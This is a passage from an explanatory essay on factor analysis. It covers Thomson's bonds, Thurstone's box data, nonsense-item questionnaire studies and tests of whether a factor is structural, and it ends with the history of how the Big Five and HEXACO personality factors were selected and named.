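The shares here are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so the other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. The square roots of the shares are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A single factor with these loadings gives exactly the same correlations, although the example contains no single cause.

Three tests are too few for this to be strong evidence, because three loadings can usually reproduce three positive correlations. A fourth test that uses 2,500 bonds correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168, as they would if the correlations came from a single common cause. Thomson's bonds therefore also pass a check that could have ruled out such a cause.

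In the example, the total of all 10,000 bonds behaves like Spearman's $g$. It correlates with the tests at exactly 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and holding it fixed removes the correlations between them. But the total is a composite, so you can raise it only by raising some of the bonds, and which tests improve depends on which bonds you raise.

Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, makes a similar point with body measurements. Nineteen measurements from the United States Air Force have a general factor much like that of sixteen ability items. The obvious name for it is size, but size does not cause people to have long arms. Arm length is one of the things that make up a person's size. (Nutrition or genes may well affect many of these measurements at once, but they are different things from size.)

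Abilities may also correlate because they help one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation for intelligence in 2006. In their model the abilities start out unrelated in childhood, and each one's growth supports the others. A child with a good memory might learn words faster, for instance, and knowing more words might make reasoning easier. Once growth has levelled off, the abilities satisfy

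$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level that ability $i$ would have reached alone and $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the help it gets from ability $j$.

Suppose four abilities have independent $K$s with equal variance, and every $M_{ij}$ is 0.2. Solving the equations gives each ability as 1.25 times its own $K$ plus about 0.42 times each of the other three $K$s. Every pair of abilities then correlates at 2/3, and a single factor with loadings of 0.82 fits perfectly. If every $M_{ij}$ is 0.1 instead, the correlations fall to 0.27, and a single factor still fits.

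The same thing can happen with whole factors. In his 2024 talk *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele considers two distinct factors, at least one of which affects the other. As the effects accumulate, a factor analysis of answers from a single point in time will often need only one factor. His example is anxiety and depression. Questionnaire items about them often fit one factor, but there is considerable evidence that each leads to the other. If such effects are possible, he says, we learn essentially nothing about how many factors there really are from finding a single one.

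A single variable can also produce two factors. VanderWeele simulated 1,000 people's answers to six items that all depended equally on one variable. Three items could not distinguish between people who were low on it, and the other three could not distinguish between people who were high on it. A one-factor model fitted the answers badly, and a two-factor model fitted them well. He suspects that this explains why a common optimism questionnaire, with three hopeful statements and three gloomy ones, keeps producing separate factors for optimism and pessimism. Strong disagreement with "I rarely count on good things happening to me" hardly distinguishes a mild optimist from an extreme one.

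### Boxes with known dimensions

Factor analysis can be tested on data whose origin is known. Thurstone did this with boxes. For 20 boxes he computed 20 variables from the length, width and height, including squares, logarithms, areas and diagonals. None of the factors he first extracted matched a dimension, but length, width and height were easy to recognize after he rotated the factors to simple structure. According to R Documentation's *ThurstoneBox20*, he had made these boxes up. According to R Documentation's *Box26*, his laboratory measured thirty real boxes for a second demonstration. Other researchers later tried balls and cups of coffee, but *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* points out that each of these studies was a single demonstration.

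In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) gave a similar problem to a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, who knows factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. Swift has 63 solid metal boxes, seven from each of nine metals. His staff measure eleven properties of each box, including thickness, volume, weight, surface area and cost per pound. All eleven can be calculated from five: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound.

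Swift ran a PCA, kept the components that had more variance than a single standardized variable, and rotated them while keeping them uncorrelated. He got three components, which accounted for 90.7% of the variance, and named them "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness". When he kept four, they looked like thickness, width, length and a mixture of density and cost, but he had no theoretical reason to prefer four to three. He then added nine properties of the metals, such as hardness and boiling point, and found five components, which he struggled to name. He called them "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length".

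Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's methods. Armstrong's data were no longer available, so they used a correlation table that Ledyard Tucker had generated by the same recipe. Swift's procedure gave almost the same results as before. They then used factor analysis instead of PCA, chose the number of factors by comparing the data with random data, let the factors correlate, and got four factors. Thickness, width and length each loaded above 1 on a factor of their own (which is possible when factors correlate) and close to zero on the others. Density and cost per pound still shared the fourth factor.

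The correlated factors mattered because the dimensions of Armstrong's boxes were correlated, and Swift's uncorrelated components could not all match them. Armstrong drew the dimensions at random but required width to be at least as great as thickness, and length at least as great as width. In 10,000 boxes that Preacher and MacCallum generated this way, thickness and width correlated at 0.60. Thurstone had allowed for correlated dimensions, remarking that tall boxes also tend to be thick and wide.

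Preacher and MacCallum also object that many of Swift's variables, such as volume, are not linear functions of the dimensions. This is true, but many of Thurstone's variables weren't either, so it cannot be the main difference between the two studies. The choice of variables may be more important, because variables that depend on one dimension alone make that dimension easier to identify. Nine of Thurstone's twenty variables were of this kind, three each for length, width and height. Swift had only one per dimension, and the rest of his measurements of shape mixed two or three dimensions.

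The merged fourth factor is a different kind of failure. Density and cost are separate properties, but there were only nine metals, and gold was both the densest and the most expensive. With so few variables for either property, the analysis had little basis for separating them. Adding aluminium boxes at the price of gold would have helped, but a different rotation would not. Armstrong similarly warns that an analyst might conclude that volume and surface area are the same thing, because they correlated at 0.97 in his boxes. A thin sheet can have as much surface area as a cube but far less volume.

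The repaired analysis is good evidence that factor analysis can find real dimensions, but weaker evidence that Swift could have known he had found them. Preacher and MacCallum chose four factors partly because the result was easy to interpret, and they already knew that the objects were boxes.

### Questions about nothing

In 2017 Andrew Maul ran a harsher test, using survey questions that were not supposed to measure anything. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias, 2020) describes Maul's three studies and reports a replication of the first. Maul took a questionnaire about whether people can change how intelligent they are and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a nonsense word invented by the philosopher W. V. Quine. He gave the altered questionnaire to 400 people. Two correlated factors accounted for 99% of the items' shared variance. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how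 consistently the items vary together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91. Scores on the nonsense version correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original.

Someone could still answer such questions by deciding whether things in general can change. So Maul removed the remaining content, first by using meaningless placeholder text in imitation Latin and then by showing only item numbers. Alpha rose to 0.96 both times, and a single factor accounted for 92% of the shared variance in the first test and 98% in the second. He concluded that survey researchers should expect good-looking results by default and not count them as evidence that a questionnaire measures something.

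Mijke Rhemtulla, Denny Borsboom and Riet van Bork replied that the items may have meant something to the people answering them. Someone who silently replaces "gavagai" with "personality" can answer all the questions sensibly. They also pointed out that the questions were interchangeable, and that a person who goes through the same mental steps each time will give similar answers. On this view, the factor analysis correctly detected that people were answering consistently.

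Arias tested the first suggestion by giving the gavagai items to 610 people and asking what they had taken the word to mean. About four in five had given it some meaning.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with the original questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Various other things | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
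| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

These results largely support the reply. People who read "gavagai" as "intelligence" were in effect taking the same questionnaire twice, and those who gave it no meaning answered much less consistently. In the full sample the items split into two factors, one for positively and one for negatively worded items, and this two-factor model fitted almost perfectly. But one factor was enough for the groups who gave the word a meaning, so the second seems to have come mostly from the 114 people who didn't.

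The largest group, however, makes the factor hard to name. Those 310 people had many different things in mind, yet their answers had an alpha of 0.94. Each person was consistent about their own topic. "Belief that gavagai can change" would match the wording of the questions, but it would not refer to a belief that these people shared or disagreed about.

Interpretation can't easily explain Maul's results with placeholder text, so Arias ran a second study with 548 people. They rated themselves on seven adjectives from a standard extraversion scale, such as "talkative" and "bold", and on seven invented ones, such as "cethonit" and "leuter". Arias used two common measures of fit, the CFI, which is close to 1 for a good model, and the RMSEA, which is close to 0. A one-factor model had a CFI of 0.85 and an RMSEA of 0.15 for the real adjectives, compared with 0.99 and 0.02 for the invented ones.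 By the usual standards, the nonsense scale therefore measured one thing better than the extraversion scale did.

Arias then compared the factor model with one that sorts people into separate classes. For the invented adjectives, a model with three classes did much better than the factor model. One class, with 223 people, mostly chose "very inaccurate", and another, with 46, stayed near the middle of the scale. The remaining 279 varied their answers, though not truly at random. People who tick the same box for every word score similarly on all seven items, and if enough people do this, the items correlate. For extraversion, the factor model did better than the class model. A third set of seven items, with ordinary but unrelated statements, showed no factor, so Maul's "default expectation" does not apply to every questionnaire.

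A habit of ticking "very inaccurate" is itself a common cause of a person's answers, so the factor model was partly right about the invented adjectives. But it wrongly represented the habits as amounts of a single trait, and a researcher who named the factor from the words in the items would have misidentified it.

### A test that can reject the causal reading

Everything that these models have in common is visible in the correlations among the items. To separate them, researchers need another variable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, worked out what such a variable can show. They call a factor structural if the items have no effects of their own on anything later, and if earlier events affect the items only through the factor. Let $Z$ be any other variable, such as whether someone received a treatment.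 If the factor is structural, $Z$ is independent of the items once the factor is fixed, and therefore

$$E(X_i \mid Z=z) = \lambda_i\,E(\eta \mid Z=z)$$

where $E$ means an average, $\eta$ is the factor, $X_i$ is an item with a mean of zero and $\lambda_i$ is its loading. The difference between two groups on item $i$ is thus $\lambda_i$ times their difference on the factor. The factor's difference is the same for every item, so it drops out when we compare two items:

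$$\lambda_i\{E(X_j \mid z)-E(X_j \mid z^*)\} = \lambda_j\{E(X_i \mid z)-E(X_i \mid z^*)\}$$

If we divide each item's difference by its loading, the result should be the same for every item. This condition applies whether $Z$ causes the factor, is an effect of it, or is only correlated with it.

Suppose a training programme changes scores on three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The table shows the changes, in standard deviations, under a common cause and under Thomson's model with 10,000 bonds. The last row uses three of the four mutually supporting abilities from the earlier example, which all have a loading of 0.82.

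| What the programme does | Change in each test | Change divided by loading |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a common cause by 0.5 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Raises 1,000 random bonds by 0.05 each | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Raises 1,000 bonds that only the first test uses by 0.05 each | 0.63, 0, 0 | 0.78, 0, 0 |
| Raises the first ability's own $K$ by 0.5 | 0.43, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.53, 0.18, 0.18 |

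Given enough people, the test would reject the causal reading for the narrow programmes in the last two rows. But it cannot distinguish a programme that improves bonds at random from one that raises a common cause. A broad influence such as an extra year of school might improve bonds at random, so broad influences that satisfy the condition support a common cause only weakly, and narrow ones are more informative.

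VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular questionnaire with five items that seem to fit a single factor. Kim and colleagues had found that among about 13,000 older Americans, those in the top third of the scale were about 26% less likely to die in the next four years than those in the bottom third, after adjustment for health, income and many other variables. When Kim and colleagues analysed the items separately, four had similar associations with survival, but the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had almost no association.

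VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used data on 12,135 people to compare the earlier answers of those who died with the answers of those who survived. Their test statistic should average about 4 if the factor is structural. It was 57.25, and a value that high would occur by chance about once in 90 billion times. This version of the test uses estimates of the loadings, which can be wrong if the leftover parts of the items are correlated. So they ran another version that needs no loadings but requires at least three groups. They formed four groups from survival and earlier exercise, and again clearly rejected the hypothesis that the factor is structural.

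In a sample this large, even a small departure from the condition can produce a tiny p-value, so the size of the difference matters more. The difference is substantial, since one item had a near-zero association with mortality while the other four were associated with reductions in risk of 15 to 28%. Dropping that item might fix the problem for mortality, but the remaining four could still differ in their relation to some other outcome.

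Rejection also leaves several explanations open. Answering a questionnaire presumably doesn't affect survival, so when VanderWeele and Vansteelandt write of items having effects, they include the effects of whatever circumstances the items reflect. Living in excellent conditions could extend a person's life even if a lack of regret has no effect. There could also be a real overall satisfaction that affects survival, along with separate effects of the things each item asks about. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still think the scale is useful as a summary, but they reject the assumption that a good fit to one factor makes it safe to ignore the items from then on.

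### Realists, empiricists and Revelle

Stephen Jay Gould had accused intelligence researchers of a similar mistake in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), which he called reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He observed that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies would all rise together over ten years. They would have a strong first principal component, but nobody would look for an entity behind it. He also used the rotation problem to argue against $g$, since Thurstone's axes divide the same correlations among several abilities.

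Gould's example shows that a strong component alone is not enough to infer a cause, but it does not show that $g$ is unreal. A factor can correspond to a real property. The boxes in Thurstone's data had lengths, so an analyst who treated the length factor as a real property of the boxes would have been right.

Some psychometricians avoid the problem by making no causal claim. Jonas and Markon (2016) treat a factor as a convenient summary of what the items share. The factor is then part of the items, roughly as boys are part of the set of people. Van Bork and colleagues accept this view when the aim is only to reduce many variables to a few. But they argue that such a factor can't explain the correlations, because the items' shared variance can't cause itself. Researchers who only want a summary also have no reason to keep what the items share and discard what is peculiar to each, whereas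 those who want to measure a common cause do.

The discarded part can be large. Revelle reports that nine questionnaire items on impulsivity correlate with one another at only 0.11 on average, while answers to the same item several weeks apart correlate at 0.52. Most of what is stable in an answer is therefore specific to the item. It is hard to see why this item-specific part should count as noise unless one already assumes that a common cause is what matters.

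In 2003, Borsboom and two colleagues argued that using latent variables at all commits researchers to realism, the view that the variables exist and that a model of them can be true. Peterson sets out their reasons in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*. Psychologists say that an estimate of someone's position on a latent variable may be wrong, and it can be wrong only if there is a true position. Estimating a loading likewise assumes that the loading has a true value. Researchers also test a model by first assuming that it is true.

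The philosopher Brian Hood objected in 2013 that people can test a hypothesis without believing it. A psychologist who fits a one-factor model may be agnostic about whether the factor exists. Hood still thought that testing such a model makes sense only if evidence could in principle justify belief in something unobserved.

Peterson, an empiricist, rejects even this weaker requirement. He thinks researchers can have good reasons for choosing one model over another without supposing that data could justify belief in latent traits. He also argues that Hood's principle leads to inconsistent beliefs when rival models fit equally well. For example, if a good fit justified belief in the causes a model describes, the same four correlations would justify believing both in one general ability and in Thomson's thousands of independent bonds.

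This is a strong objection to treating fit as sufficient evidence. It is less convincing against Hood's principle, which is only that justification is possible in principle, whether from fit or from other evidence. Spearman's and Thomson's models, for example, predict the same correlations but different effects of narrow training. Borsboom's argument about error has a similar limit. An estimate of a person's total over all 10,000 bonds could also be wrong, so the existence of a true value does not make that value a cause.

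Revelle cares more about whether factors are useful than whether they exist. He calls them "convenient fictions" and thinks psychologists have spent too much effort on making scales measure one thing and too little on making them predict anything. His example uses ten items about everyday activities, five more typical of women and five more typical of men. Each group of five is close to measuring one thing, and the resulting scales correlate with gender at 0.56 and 0.52, but with each other at only 0.06. A general factor accounts for only about 15% of the variance in the combined scale, which makes it a poor measure by the usual standards. But the combined scale correlates with gender at 0.74, as expected when adding two nearly unrelated predictors, since (0.56 + 0.52)/√(2 + 2 × 0.06) ≈ 0.74.

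Jane Loevinger had argued against this approach in 1957. Borrowing a comparison from the economist Jacob Marschak, she said that a test built only for prediction contributes no more to psychology than rules for boiling an egg contribute to chemistry. Revelle replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more important in practice than years of studying chemistry. An employer who wants to know which applicants will do well can ignore the causes as long as future applicants resemble past ones, but a school that wants to raise its pupils' abilities has to consider the causes. If van der Maas and colleagues are right, the benefits of good teaching in one subject should spread to the others. If Thomson is right, the benefits will extend only to tasks that use the same bonds, so the school should teach a bit of everything.

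## How the Big Five were selected, counted and named

Thurstone knew before his analysis that his boxes had a length, a width and a height. Nobody has such a list for personality, so psychologists looked for traits in the dictionary. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another will become single words in some or all of the world's languages. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces the hypothesis to Francis Galton in 1884. *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (Saucier, 1997) includes a second claim in the hypothesis, that the more important a characteristic is, the more fully a language represents it.

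The dictionary also helps with sampling. One could write any number of questionnaire items, so no set of them is a fair sample of all possible items. The common adjectives of a language are a finite list, which a psychologist can at least try to sample fairly. But the lexical hypothesis is about what people notice in each other and find worth naming. It doesn't imply that related words have a single cause, or specify which words are about personality.

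The best-known result of this research is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism) and a fifth factor with several competing names. Thurstone found five factors in 1934, after asking 1,300 people to think of someone they knew and underline which of sixty adjectives they would use to describe that person. Goldberg doesn't credit him with discovering the Big Five, because the sixty adjectives were too odd a collection to produce today's factors. So two studies can find different factors even when they agree on the number.

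### From 17,953 words to 20 scales

The words behind the Big Five come from a dictionary search by Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert. Raymond Cattell shortened their list so that people could use it to rate one another, and Warren Norman shortened it again. Most of the numbers in the table come from *Big-Five Model* (2017), by the personality psychologist John A. Johnson.

| Step | What remained | Basis of the choice |
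|---|---|---|
| Allport and Odbert search an unabridged dictionary (1936) | 17,953 words | The word describes personality or personal behaviour |
| They single out stable traits | 4,504 words | Their own judgment |
| Cattell groups synonyms and opposites (1940s) | 171 clusters | His judgment and that of a literature student, with additions from psychology |
| Cattell merges clusters that correlate | 67 clusters | Acquaintances' ratings of 100 adults |
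| Cattell shortens the list again | 35 scales | Mostly thinking about the content |
| Norman picks the clearest scales (1963) | 20 scales | Four for each of five factors already found |

Cattell had no computer when he merged the clusters, so his team spread the correlations out on a gymnasium floor and crawled around looking for high values. He had to shorten the list drastically to analyse it, but his accounts of how he did so don't always agree. He also added technical terms, many of them about mental illness. Peabody and Goldberg (1989) point out in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* that this gave the list more than its share of scales for emotional stability.

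Norman wanted scales that measured one factor each, so he passed over any that fell between two factors. Later researchers often reused his 20 scales. Peabody and Goldberg note that the factors then stay in the same positions, because there are no scales between them to shift them. A new study with Norman's scales can test whether other people give similar ratings, but not whether other words would give similar factors.

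### The words they left out

Allport and Odbert set aside three-quarters of their words. They excluded 4,541 words for temporary states and activities, such as "scared", 3,682 miscellaneous words for things like looks and talents, and 5,226 social evaluations, such as "fascinating" and "insignificant". They thought an evaluation reflects a person's effect on others, or the speaker's approval, more than it describes the person. This is reasonable for "awful" but less convincing for "honest" or "greedy", which describe what someone tends to do as well as expressing approval or disapproval.

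In *On the Curious History of the Big Six*, Saucier (2019) used ratings by ten judges to identify common adjectives that are highly relevant to morality, then traced how the English and German studies up to 1993 had treated them. The selections behind the Big Five had partly or completely left out words about morality, integrity and honesty. Saucier argues that this made a sixth factor harder to find.

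That factor is the H in HEXACO, a model that Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed from word studies in several languages. The letters stand for honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. In 2004 Ashton, Lee and colleagues brought together similar six-factor results from Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, counted the words that recurred. The most frequent for the new factor were "honest", "sincere" and "hypocritical", followed by "loyal", "conceited" and "greedy". The other factors also changed. Words about temper, such as "patient" and "hot-headed", moved to agreeableness, and emotionality ranged from "vulnerable" and "sentimental" to "courageous".

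The omission of moral words can't be the whole explanation, because these six-factor studies had also excluded highly evaluative words. Unlike Cattell's work, they used hundreds of separate adjectives, mostly in other languages. According to Saucier, many of the studies that had confirmed the Big Five also give the six factors if researchers extract one more. Whether the sixth factor appeared therefore depended on how many factors researchers extracted as well as on which words they used.

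A moral factor had appeared in a 1989 study by Peabody and Goldberg. They chose 57 pairs of opposites, such as warm–cold, to represent the common English trait words. Students used the pairs to rate themselves and people they knew, and four judges rated how similar the words were in meaning, without thinking of anyone in particular. The judges' ratings produced a factor of values (honest–dishonest, moral–immoral, fair–unfair) that was larger than emotional stability. In the students' ratings of people, the sixth factor differed from one data set to the next, so Peabody and Goldberg kept five. Including moral words was not enough to produce a consistent sixth factor, at least with 57 scales and fewer than 160 raters in each sample.

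It is also hard to say which words are evaluations. Saucier had 15 graduate students sort 540 familiar adjectives into dispositions, temporary conditions, social evaluations and physical characteristics. The set included standard markers of the Big Five, adjectives chosen because they measure one factor clearly. On average, about seven of the 15 students classified an agreeableness marker as a social evaluation, and only about four as a disposition. For an emotional stability marker, about eight chose temporary condition and four chose disposition. Strictly excluding temporary conditions and evaluations would have removed many of the words that define these two factors.

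In 1987, Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller excluded neither group. They took 400 words from sampled dictionary pages and found seven factors. Five were roughly the Big Five, and the other two consisted of strong praise, such as "outstanding", and strong condemnation, such as "evil". Saucier criticizes the sampling because familiar words for people are concentrated on a few pages, especially those with words that begin with "dis-", "self-" or "un-". Taking one word per page misses many of these and picks up obscure words like "rhadamanthine". By 2009, eight studies in seven languages had used wide selections of words, and by Saucier's count none had replicated the Big Five.

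### Settling on five

Cattell extracted twelve factors from his 35 scales, added four that he considered necessary, and built a questionnaire to measure all sixteen. Donald Fiske found only five in 1949, using 22 of Cattell's variables. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, two Air Force psychologists who hoped to use peer ratings to help select pilots, then found the same five in eight datasets.

John Digman was late to accept that there were five factors, and as recently as 1977 he had argued for at least ten in children's personalities. In 1978, while preparing to teach a course on factor analysis, he collected correlation tables from classic studies for his students. He found clerical errors in two of Cattell's tables. He also noticed that the factors from different studies matched closely when he rotated five, but not when he rotated six or more.

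Keeping the largest number of factors found consistently across several studies is a sensible rule, but the result depends on what the studies have in common, and many of these had used Cattell's scales. Norman suspected that there were more factors than those scales could reveal. He went back to the dictionary and sorted 1,431 trait words into 75 groups by meaning, but he never analysed ratings of them. Goldberg analysed such ratings, and in 1990 he reported that ten different factor-analytic procedures had given virtually identical results. He had earlier described these results as "data speaking for themselves".

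The ten analyses are good evidence that the five factors don't depend on a particular formula, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on the choice of words. All ten used the same ratings and the same 75 groups of words, which Norman had put together after confirming the five factors. Goldberg partly addressed this concern by analyzing 479 common words in smaller groups of synonyms. The same five factors appeared in two samples of self-ratings and two of peer ratings, and no factor beyond the fifth appeared in all four. He concluded that Norman had been wrong to expect more factors, but six-factor results from other languages have since made Norman's suspicion more plausible.

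Saucier's 1997 study is the most direct test of how the choice of words affects the number of factors, because he changed the words and kept the people the same. He identified the 500 most familiar English adjectives for describing people, after excluding a few such as "pregnant" and "bald". Seven hundred adults rated themselves on all of them, and 201 students rated an acquaintance. He then analysed the full set and three narrower selections. He measured stability as the average of two checks, with a maximum of 1. The first was whether the self-ratings and acquaintance ratings gave similar loadings, and the second was whether random halves of the words gave people similar factor scores.

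| Words analysed | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors | 7 factors | 8 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 455, without physical characteristics | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 252 dispositions, broadly defined | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 239 dispositions and states | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

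Saucier concluded that five factors suit dispositions and seven suit wider selections, because stability falls beyond those numbers. The pattern is clear in the last row but not in the one above it, where four factors were slightly more stable than five, and six were almost as stable. Three factors were the most stable in every row, and they were nearly the same whichever words he used, with correlations of 0.95 or more between selections. They resembled extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, with parts of the other two Big Five factors spread among them. Saucier also compared the data with random data, the method that had helped to repair Tom Swift's analysis, and the comparison suggested as many as 30 factors.

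The two extra factors in the full set were attractiveness and a seventh factor that is hard to name. Its strongest word was "good-for-nothing", and it included other insults such as "corrupt", "evil" and "stupid", but also "homeless" and "blind", which are not insults. Saucier suggests that what the words have in common is that they apply to few people, which makes the answers to all of them lopsided in the same way.

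The choice of people to rate also affects the factors. When Peabody and Goldberg analysed the students' ratings of people they liked, agreeableness accounted for 13% of the total variance. For people they disliked, it accounted for 11%. When both groups were analysed together, it accounted for 23%, because the people rated now differed much more in how warm and kind they seemed. Many later studies used only self-ratings or ratings of friends, which makes agreeableness look smaller.

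### Counting factors in questionnaires

Questionnaires have a similar problem, since their writers usually have a number of factors in mind. *Principled failure to detect a five-factor structure* applies PCA to the individual items of the NEO-PI-R, Costa and McCrae's 240-item inventory for the five factors. Researchers often analyse the inventory's 30 subscales instead, six for each intended factor, which builds in some of the structure before the analysis starts. Without this grouping, PCA of the individual items showed no systematic tendency to produce five factors.

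This result undermines the argument that five factors emerge whenever someone analyses personality data, without the analyst specifying that number. The items may still measure the Big Five, and an analyst who asks for five factors may well get the expected ones.

In *Machine‐Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined answers from 1,336,840 people to several Big Five questionnaires. They used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative loadings, so an item can add to a factor but can't mark its opposite end. They looked for numbers of factors at which the same items stayed together in different parts of the sample, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The groupings were stable with two and five factors, and less stable with three and four. The five factors were the Big Five, as one would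 expect from questionnaires written to measure them.

In the two-factor solution, items for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness formed one factor, which Zhuang and colleagues named Social Adaptation. Items for neuroticism and openness, such as "Worry about things" and "Love to daydream", formed the other, which they named Spontaneous Mentation. Earlier researchers had also proposed two broad factors, but they grouped agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (low neuroticism) into one, usually called Stability, and extraversion and openness into the other, usually called Plasticity.

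The ban on negative loadings probably explains part of the disagreement. PCA and ordinary factor analysis, which let opposite traits share a factor, gave different two-factor solutions, although Zhuang and colleagues recovered their two groups by separating the positive loadings from the negative ones. People who score high on neuroticism tend to score lower on extraversion and conscientiousness. If the neuroticism items were reverse-scored, as emotional stability, they would correlate positively with those traits and might well join Social Adaptation. Reversing the scoring only changes some signs in PCA, but it can change which items group together in a method without negative loadings.

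Zhuang and colleagues also found that their two factors captured differences in brain connectivity among 988 people better than the Big Five did. The correlation between predicted and actual positions was highest, at about 0.22, almost exactly along the Spontaneous Mentation axis. Unlike a count of factors, this is evidence from outside the questionnaire, but the relation is weak. The Big Five did better for some other purposes, since measures of emotional and psychiatric problems were most closely related to neuroticism, and cognitive tests to openness.

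### Culture, Intellect or Openness

The dispute over the fifth factor began with Cattell's choice of scales. He had written scales for rating people's intellect, but he replaced them all with an intelligence test in his 1947 studies and then left the test out of his later ones. This removed most of the words about intellect. Tupes and Christal named the factor Culture based on the scales that remained. Norman measured it with four scales, whose favourable ends were artistically sensitive, intellectual, polished and refined, and imaginative.

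Others had named similar factors differently. Fiske had called his Inquiring Intellect, and in the 1960s Edgar Borgatta chose Intelligence and Gene Smith chose Refinement. Peabody and Goldberg then put words about intelligence back into the list. Of their 57 scales, intelligent–unintelligent was most closely related to the fifth factor, and they argued that Intellect was the better name. Goldberg calls the name Culture a historical accident, but it fairly described Norman's four scales. Intellect became more suitable because the added words had changed the factor.

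The name Openness to Experience came from a questionnaire that Paul Costa and Robert McCrae had before they adopted a five-factor model. It had three scales, for neuroticism, extraversion and openness, whose initials gave the NEO inventory its name. Costa and McCrae learned of the word studies in the early 1980s and invited Goldberg to Baltimore in 1983. By then they had given 40 of his scales, and 40 new ones of their own, to people in their long-term study. They added agreeableness and conscientiousness to their questionnaire and kept openness as the fifth factor.

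Studies in other languages helped explain the disagreement. Saucier compared six studies that had used words for dispositions. The German, Czech and English studies included many words for abilities and talents, and their fifth factor was clearly Intellect. The Dutch, Italian and Hungarian studies included few such words, and the fifth factor varied. The Dutch factor emphasized words like "critical" and "rebellious", the Italian one was about being unconventional, and the Hungarian researchers called theirs Integrity. The Hungarian researchers found a factor like Intellect only when they extracted six factors.

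Ostendorf and Angleitner (1994), in *Reflections on different labels for Factor V*, also concluded that clear versions of Intellect had appeared only where researchers counted abilities and talents as traits. They saw the factor as a category with fuzzy boundaries, whose meaning depends on which examples are included, and put intellect, imagination and creativity at its core. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether intelligence belongs to personality, which rotating the factors cannot settle. Researchers who think it does will include "clever" and "gifted" in their word list and are likely to find Intellect.

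The names also refer to measures that differ in practice. In Saucier's sample, scores on Goldberg's fifth factor correlated at 0.53 with scores on the fifth factor of the NEO-PI-R, so they shared only about 28% of their variance. People had filled in the two questionnaires about a year apart, which lowers the correlation somewhat. The correlation was 0.70 for emotional stability, whose content nobody disputes. But it was also 0.53 for agreeableness, so the fifth factor is not the only one the two traditions measure differently. Goldberg gives the example of warmth, which belongs to extraversion in the NEO inventory and to agreeableness in the word studies.

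Goldberg calls the disagreement about the fifth factor "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment". He and others in the lexical tradition often avoided it by numbering the factors I to V, in Norman's order. Each factor covers hundreds of traits, and one word rarely fits them all. Goldberg also kept finding slightly different versions of the five factors, depending on the words, the people and the method. For years he published none of his analyses while he looked for a notation that could distinguish these versions, like the names for positions in chess. Numerals at least make it possible to describe precisely a word that falls between two factors. "Warm" can be written as II+/I+, meaning that it belongs mainly to the positive end of Factor II and secondarily to the positive end of Factor I.

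Numbering factors avoids describing their content, but it still suggests that Factor V in one study is the same as Factor V in another. The Dutch and German results give little reason to assume this. Goldberg compares the choice of axes to the work of early mapmakers, who could have used any set of perpendicular axes and eventually agreed on north–south and east–west. He expected psychologists to agree on standard positions too, partly for aesthetic and practical reasons. Such a convention would make results easier to compare, but it would not show that the agreed axes are the ones along which people really differ.

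Each name influenced what researchers measured next. Those who reused Norman's scales for Culture kept asking about refinement and artistic sensitivity. Goldberg's markers for Intellect include adjectives such as "intellectual", "creative" and "imaginative". Costa and McCrae divided Openness into fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas and values, and wrote items for each, although only the items on ideas are close to what Goldberg meant by Intellect. These choices affect later analyses. Spontaneous Mentation depends heavily on items about daydreaming and fantasy, which are in the questionnaires because their writers were measuring openness. When Zhuang and colleagues tested their solutions across countries, the openness item "Feel others' emotions" sometimes moved to agreeableness. Someone would be much more likely to write this item for a scale called Openness to Experience than for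 one called Intellect.

### Block's objection and the case from replication

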